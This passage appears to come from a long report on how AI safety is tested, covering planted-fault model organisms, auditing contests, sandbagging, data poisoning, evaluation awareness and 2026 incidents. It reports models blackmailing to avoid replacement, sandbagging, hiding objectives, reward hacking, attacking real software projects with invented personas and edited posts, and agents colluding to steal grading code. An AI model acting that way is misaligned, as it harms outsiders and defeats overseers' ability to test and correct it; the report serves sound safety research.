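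In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run. This removed whatever influence the ministers had over the first developer, and a company's drill for withdrawing its own model would not have helped them. Participants in all three countries spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to agree beforehand on what counts as one.

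### Talking about a shutdown and doing one

A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody has the authority to act, that two plans conflict or that there is no plan. It costs little and is the only safe way to explore some of these scenarios. Google's programme began with role-playing. But when a participant announces that the government will isolate a data centre, the exercise treats this as done, so nobody discovers that the contact's phone number is out of date or that the switch does not work. Google found flaws like these by carrying out its plans.

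Some parts of these scenarios would be safe to carry out. A water company could run its pumps by hand for an hour. Officials could telephone an AI developer on a Sunday night and time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to withdraw a model. In one of RAND's sessions, participants pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks they planned to use. They said they would need a separate, trusted system, and they could hold the next exercise on one.

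## Models trained to misbehave so that detection can be tested

If an AI company's safety checks have never caught a dishonest model, its models may be honest or its checks may not work. To try to find out which, researchers train a model to have a bad trait, such as hiding how capable it is, and ask people or programs that have not been told the trait to find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species. This method is the closest laboratory counterpart to fault injection because the researchers know which fault they introduced.

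### Planting bugs to count the natural ones

Programmers had the idea of planting faults to test detection before AI researchers did. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg, a computer scientist, proposed secretly adding errors to a program to keep its testers alert and measure how many errors they found. He borrowed the idea from an American air-defence system, which displayed artificial aircraft to keep operators attentive as they watched radar screens all day. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM used planted bugs to estimate how many natural ones a program contained.

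Suppose someone plants 20 bugs, and testers find 15 of them (75%) along with 6 natural ones. If they also found 75% of the natural bugs, there were originally 6 / 0.75 = 8, and two remain. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the general formula for the original number of natural bugs as N = S × n / v, where S is the number of bugs planted, v the number of those found, and n the number of natural bugs found.

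Planted bugs also help testers judge how far to trust a search that finds no natural bugs. Suppose testers find all 19 planted bugs and no natural ones. If there were also one natural bug, just as easy to find as the others, each of the 20 would be equally likely to be found last. The testers would find all the planted bugs before the natural one only one time in 20, so they can be about 95% confident that the natural bug does not exist.

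Both calculations assume that planted bugs are as easy to find as natural ones. If the natural bugs in the first example were only half as easy to find, the testers found 37.5% of them. The program then had 16 natural bugs and ten remain, five times the original estimate. Testers most need to count the bugs that are hard to find. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), the method has worked for errors that are easy to find but failed for hard ones, probably because people struggle to invent realistic errors.

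### Safety training that left the fault in place

The best-known early model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to pursue a harmful objective when the input contained a certain trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They then tried to remove this hidden response, called a backdoor, with standard safety training.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how the backdoors could survive training on examples of good behaviour, training on human ratings, and even adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. In some cases this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked.

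This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a bad trait, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. The researchers also knew which trait they had planted, whereas an auditor at an AI company would have to find it first. Testing whether an auditor can do that requires a blind experiment.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment at Anthropic and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. AI companies often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models sometimes give high scores to answers people would not like. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude to seek high scores from reward models whether or not the answers served its users.

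They planted this objective in three stages. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated these stages on an openly available model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The original researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, but held back five to see whether it would pursue the objective in new cases. The replicated model exploited the five it had not been trained to act on. Finally, the researchers trained the model to hide its objective when questioned. One of the invented biases was that reward models harshly penalise any answer that admits to such flaws, so hiding the objective also helped the model pursue it.

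Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

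The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result cannot show which mattered more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the success largely to the training data. If so, the test was easier than a real audit might be, because the data included documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. A bad trait that developed by accident might have no such documents. Four teams and one model are also too few to treat "three out of four" as a detection rate that would hold elsewhere.

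One successful method exploited a gap in the concealment training. The model had learned to keep its secret when it wrote as the assistant, but not when auditors made it write the user's next message. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that having the model write the user's message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of the original model's samples, and a prompt describing the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. On their own copy of the model, both methods almost always failed after concealment training. The weakness therefore depended on how the researchers had planted the trait, so auditors could not count on finding it in another dishonest model.

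A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI auditor, which they could run many times. It found the objective in only 13% of attempts, limited by its tendency to fixate on an early guess. When they ran many auditors in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had used this model while developing the auditor, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

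### Adding innocent models

A fair test of detection needs honest models as well as dishonest ones, because an auditor that accuses every model will catch every dishonest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute that included honest models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

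A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three were honest. The team also gave models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

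The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. The probes had correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger, but they also responded to the double negatives, and the team did not know when to trust the probes. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but got only two of the five right, the same score they would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

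Training on a single correct worked example from the test was enough to restore each sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so it was an unreliable way to tell the two apart. A company that only wants to know what its model can do doesn't need that distinction, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as a precaution. It worked here because the team knew which task was affected and had correct answers to it, but someone trying to remove a backdoor may not know what triggers it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training may restore a password-locked model's abilities more easily than those of a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

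Anthropic had a better result with models that did not hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. One saboteur, when asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled the monitor's checks for deception and said it had fixed the problem. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations across the models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results.

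The researcher identified all five models correctly, which guessing would achieve only one time in 32. Working alone, the automated auditor identified one of the three sabotaging models. It had usually described the sabotage accurately in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them into a report and a set of average scores. Netflix's totals can hide a fault that affects one brand of television for the same reason.

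Treutlein and colleagues rightly claim only that the audit can catch saboteurs that don't try to hide. The UK team, unlike Anthropic's auditor, faced opponents who had designed their models to defeat it, but the two contests differ in too many other ways to say how much concealment mattered.

### Fifty-six models with fourteen traits

Five models are too few to compare detection methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56, with four versions for each of 14 traits. The traits include flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The team planted the trait in half of the models with example conversations that displayed it, and in the other half with documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method.

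The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and finished every investigation with ten guesses. The table gives the share of investigations in which at least one guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Trait found |
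|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from a standard set of automated behaviour tests | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts the model's answers for it in many ways | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that makes the model continue plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |

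Two of the tools made the auditor worse. The honesty tool often led models to claim faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those. The helpers mattered because the auditor used tools poorly without them. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could ask for plain-text continuations without a helper, it never did. A newer auditor would probably use the tools better, so the ranking may already be out of date.

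These rates are also generous because the auditor had ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones. Every model in the set had a planted trait, so the table doesn't measure false alarms on models without one. Each percentage comes from 896 investigations (56 × 16) but only 14 traits, and a different set of traits could change it considerably.

How the researchers planted a trait greatly affected how often the auditor found it. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor found 51.3% of traits planted with documents and milder concealment training, but 22.2% of those planted with conversations and stronger concealment training. If an auditor found three natural bad traits in a new model, Mills's formula would put the total at about six with the first rate and 13 or 14 with the second. We don't know which rate is closer to the truth, because we don't know which kind of planted trait is more like a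 natural one.

### Traces of the planting

Some detection methods work by picking up traces of how a model acquired a trait. For example, AuditBench includes models trained to praise only Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor had these models write users' messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because they had learned the trait from such conversations. These messages helped the auditor find the trait in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder concealment training, whereas it rarely found the trait without this tool.

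In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found signs like these in the internal activity of 33 model organisms. They gave each model and its original version the first few words of random web pages and compared their internal activity. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary", although the pages had nothing to do with food. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of a model's training as one that could only chat with the model.

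Minder and colleagues think these traces are a by-product of training on a single subject, since mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them. Companies train their models on far more varied text, so a bad trait that arose from that training might leave no such trace. Tools that do well on model organisms may therefore do worse on real models.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless traits in models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions displayed a given trait about equally often. Even so, the success of four tools for reading the models' internal activity varied widely between versions. The most realistic method, which worked the trait into the model's normal training, often produced the versions that were hardest to read. Traits that a model picked up by imitating another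 model's answers were generally harder still to read.

Planting can also make a trait harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of those versions and found that the training had damaged some of them, so that they knew less or repeated themselves in conversation. A tool that translates internal activity into words revealed the trait better in the less damaged versions, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The error can therefore run in either direction, and an auditor cannot correct for it just by lowering every success rate. Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest checking each organism for damage before using it and, if necessary, partly blending it back into the original model.

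Critics can fairly object that these last experiments used very small models and harmless traits, such as a fixation on submarines. The objection about size applies less to the audits that Marks, Treutlein and their colleagues ran on versions of Claude, but those models also had a trait that somebody chose and wrote training material for.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted directly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure computer code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The misbehaviour is partly natural, because the models were deliberately trained to write the insecure code but not to give the other harmful answers.

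*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on different mixtures of correct and incorrect data, which offer a useful test of whether tools can find a trait before it shows in behaviour. Behavioural tests detected no misalignment until somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was incorrect, but a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment appeared at only 5%. This is encouraging for tools that examine models' internal activity, although the researchers already knew which pattern to look for, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar trait would not.

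Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that these models represent a dangerous AI well. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, researchers asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, and it took the same position every time. A version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of what it was. A model that contradicts itself this way is a doubtful stand-in for one that patiently pursues a hidden plan.

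The second paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), reports training a model on harmless aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to the usual test questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned. An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of what researchers measure as misalignment may be general disruption from narrow training. A detector could then score well by recognising the disruption, without being able to recognise bad aims.

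Anthropic came closer to natural conditions in November 2025 with a study of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating, for example by fooling the program that checks the work. A model trained on coding tasks where cheating was possible learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never directly rewarded. Further safety training with ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversational tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, so an audit that relied on conversation would have missed the problem.

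This supports one lesson from the sleeper agents, that safety training can improve a model's behaviour in tests without removing the problem elsewhere. Nobody planted a trigger this time, but the researchers did choose tasks that allowed cheating, so the study shows that such a trait can develop in training but doesn't measure how often this happens.

The same study found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable almost eliminated the worst of the wider misbehaviour. The researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic now uses it in training Claude.

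### Training data that passes inspection

A company could also try to stop bad traits earlier by inspecting its training data. It might search each new batch for harmful content or train a test model on the batch and see how that model behaves.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem that even a patient inspector might miss. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, and none from anybody else.

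Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links German to the name Michael by elimination. Every example in the first set has both a list of numbers and the name, so the model can't tell from that set which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists then rule out numbers alone. Each set is almost harmless by itself, and an inspector who tested them separately would approve both. Engineers who inject faults one at a time can likewise miss weaknesses that appear only when two faults occur together.

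The effect also appears with inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating that came with an instruction permitting it, and its rate of misaligned answers was 6.7%, close to the untrained model's. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% with the permitting instruction present but did not change with an ordinary instruction. Most of these experiments used a model with eight billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to leading models, which are far larger. But the experiments show that testing a batch of data on its own can give the wrong result.

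### Using planted traits anyway

People who build model organisms can reply that a detector which misses planted traits has already failed, however artificial the traits are. This is a good argument for rejecting methods, because it would be unwise to trust a method with real models when it could not find a planted fault. After the UK contest, no company should rely on reading a model's answers to rule out sandbagging.

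The reply doesn't always hold, because a planted trait may be harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might write down such reasoning, and an auditor could read it. A method that failed in their contest could therefore still catch some natural cases. It would remain inadequate against a malicious developer, who could do what the red team did.

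Success in these tests is harder to interpret than failure. When Marks told VentureBeat in 2025 that Anthropic could "probably catch it in all the cases", the main evidence came from a test with a single planted objective, and later contests gave much lower detection rates. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues advise testing each tool on traits planted in many ways, since nobody knows which way best imitates a future model. A cautious company would plan around the lowest detection rate, which in AuditBench is 22%, not 51%. Even that figure could be too high for a trait that arose naturally and is unlike any of the 14 planted ones, and it was measured on models far weaker than those that worry people most.

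Weinberg's original purpose depends much less on realism. The artificial aircraft kept radar operators attentive and showed which of them were missing things. An AI company could likewise train models to commit sabotage and occasionally include one in its routine audits without telling the auditors. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the auditor knew it was a game and had two hours set aside for it. An unannounced test would show whether auditors still read the worst conversations when they are busy, have audited dozens of harmless models and expect to find nothing.

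## Tests that give AI models a chance to misbehave

Planting traits in a model tests whether auditors can catch a bad one. A company also needs to know whether its own unaltered model would misbehave given the chance. To find out, researchers give the model a job, such as managing a firm's email, and then a motive or an opportunity to do something wrong. The people, documents and computer systems are invented, so whatever the model does should harm nobody. The researchers run the scenario many times and count how often the model misbehaves. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, considers finding out what a model will do much harder than measuring what it can do.

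### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) made the method widely known. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models behaved well in a control version with no planned replacement and no conflict between the model's goals and the firm's.

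The control shows that the situation caused the blackmail. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% rate in this scenario doesn't measure how often Opus 4 would blackmail people at work.

A few months later OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tried to train such behaviour away. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions before acting, then ran them on 26 tests unlike the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also said more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that suspecting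 a test itself reduced covert actions. An unknown part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

### Eight models in a hacking exercise

By late 2026, models were far more capable, and AISI was testing for a more worrying kind of misbehaviour. That July, a model in one of its cybersecurity tests had attacked a real software project. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation that AISI built in response. In each of its 100 scenarios, the model must break into a practice network defined in its instructions. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. This might tempt the model to carry out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the target uses but somebody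 else maintains.

In the simulation, a second model uses an auditing program called Petri to invent the result of every command. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in these scenarios, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
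|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

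The last two models have the same score, apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that one would not work. A clean result like GPT-5.5's is weak evidence of how a more capable model with the same inclinations would behave. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

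The rates depend heavily on the scenario and its instructions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues used a model to write the scenarios and asked it for situations likely to produce this behaviour. They then took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most and added one line to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. That is a large drop, but a company would not want an agent that ignores a clear limit in about one run in twelve.

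In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time it received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automatic. Testers commonly use such messages to keep an agent working when nobody is there to answer, so this is a weakness in how people run agents as well as in the model.

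### A server does not suspect a drill

An AI model can notice that a scenario looks contrived and change its behavior accordingly. In this respect, models resemble staff more than servers. A server that loses its connection runs the same recovery code whether an engineer or a power cut is responsible, but people can respond differently to a drill than to a real failure, which is why Robbins tried to make Amazon's drills convincing.

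Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Needham and colleagues in 2025. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In one test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

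Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs of the hacking exercise, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included testing alignment. That figure is probably higher than the share of runs in which it suspected an alignment test at the time, because being asked can prompt the idea.

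Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are compatible with AISI's 96%, because the tests were different and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it.

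Models also suspect they are being tested when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model stated it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told they were serving real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. Developers therefore need to compare how often a model mentions testing in safety tests and in real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for the Beam model. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), where Beam sometimes remarked on the attempt, which may be desirable.

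### What 300 clean runs are worth

If a model never misbehaves in 300 runs, its rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. But if it considered in 96% of those runs that it might be in an alignment test, only 12 runs remain in which it didn't. Twelve runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a rate as high as 22%, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05.

The bound that applies depends on whether the suspicion changed what the model did. If it didn't, all 300 runs count. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the 288 runs in which it suspected one are no evidence of how it behaves in real use. The other 12 may also mislead, because their scenarios might be the least tempting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that has already declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model brought up testing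 too often.

A model's suspicions can also make it look worse than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack a "person" it would leave alone in reality. In AISI's hacking exercise, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. This makes its 32% hard to interpret, although the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the world was real. Mythos 5 wrote this in under 10% of runs, so its 60% is better evidence of how it would act in reality.

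Anthropic's later models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

AISI also tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of sabotage in four models. This is reassuring about crude or impulsive sabotage, but a more sophisticated model might wait until it was confident of success.

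### Making the scenery convincing

One response is to build more realistic scenarios. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which looks more like real use. If the judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time. With the standard version of Petri, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the test 10% of the time, and GPT-5.5 picked it 1% of the time.

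They improved the tests by revising each of the simulator's steps before it was taken. The simulator drafts four possible next steps, a copy of the model under test criticises each draft, and the simulator rewrites it. After two rounds of this, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but reached only 6% with GPT-5.5 and 7% with Claude Opus 4.8. In coding tests, giving the model the same surrounding software that real customers use helped further. Despite these gains, every model could still usually spot the test when asked to look for it.

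The method also relies on advice from the model being tested. This is reasonable for current models, but a model with the goal of recognising its tests would have no reason to point out the flaws that make them recognisable.

More realistic scenarios also produced different misbehaviour, some of which the standard tests had missed. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the standard tests largely because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found blatant wrongdoing and could not reach a person. The realistic versions rarely created such situations, and its score improved. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic versions. It had refused openly harmful requests in the standard tests, but it went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning.

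Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using the same computing power for longer tests with more attempts, which produced more misbehaviour but less realism. This approach is better for finding out whether a model can misbehave at all, but realism matters more when testers want to trust a test that finds no misbehaviour.

### Does the suspicion change anything?

*Agentic Misalignment* included an early test of whether a model behaves differently when it thinks a scenario is real. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. A model with those two rates that suspected a test 96% of the time would commit blackmail in about 8.4% of runs (0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55.1%), even though it would do so more than half the time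 when it thought the situation was real.

The comparison does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random. When the model reasons more carefully, it might be more likely both to spot the test and to avoid blackmail. In a stronger experiment, researchers can keep the scenario the same and reduce the suspicion, by finding a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use and suppressing it while the model works. If misbehaviour rises, the suspicion was probably reducing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which altering a model's internal activity made it behave more as it would in real use. The alteration may affect more than the suspicion, so such experiments also need a comparison with random changes of the same size.

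Outside evaluators usually cannot do this, because they can only send a model messages. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal activity, and that without it they may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control. cheema complains that Anthropic, which has this access, reports how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test but little or nothing about how much the suspicion changed its behaviour, or in which direction. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and evaluation awareness would no longer matter if a model did that.

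### A test on the open internet

AISI's July 2026 test was meant to compare a new practice network with an existing one and to measure how well models could hack, not to be a staged scenario. Seven models made 122 attempts between them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI isolated the machines from its other systems but left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability. Both choices were common in such tests.

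In ten of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, and, when somebody objected, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

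On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged in its first report that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

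Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents built on the work of others. If they had been, the true rate under those conditions would probably lie between 11% and 35%. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed, which strengthened the temptation to overstep. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

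### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", so its obvious excuse is that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. During long jobs, a program periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let some copies of the model continue from there and asked other copies about the situation.

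With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, the copies that carried on with the task still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 still did. The excuse therefore explains little, because the model could answer correctly and still do the wrong thing when it had a task to finish. Tests that only ask models what they would do may miss this behavior.

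The model's arguments that the maintainer was fake were poor. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Every argument the researchers judged invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks encourages it, but describe the evidence for that cause as indirect.

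Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but it often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they suspected they were being tested.

Anthropic had found four similar cases, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests that one partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A second search covered 481 million and found no others as serious. In the *System Card* (2026)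 for its September models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after these disclosures.

Because of these cases, testers and developers shouldn't dismiss an attack in a staged scenario just because the model explained that its target was fictional. Mythos 5 gave the same explanation while it was attacking a real person.

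### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. They too were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers.

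The agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on others' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. This undermined the test's purpose as well as its safety, because a score means little if the agents being tested can access the grading program.

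Unlike in AISI's incident, the agents in this one got into another company's systems. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but they could read one another's messages, so one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. The 58% is therefore not a sound estimate of the chance that a single agent would join such an attack. The incident is better evidence of what a large group can do once its members are in contact than of how any one of them would behave alone.

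### Who sets the blast radius
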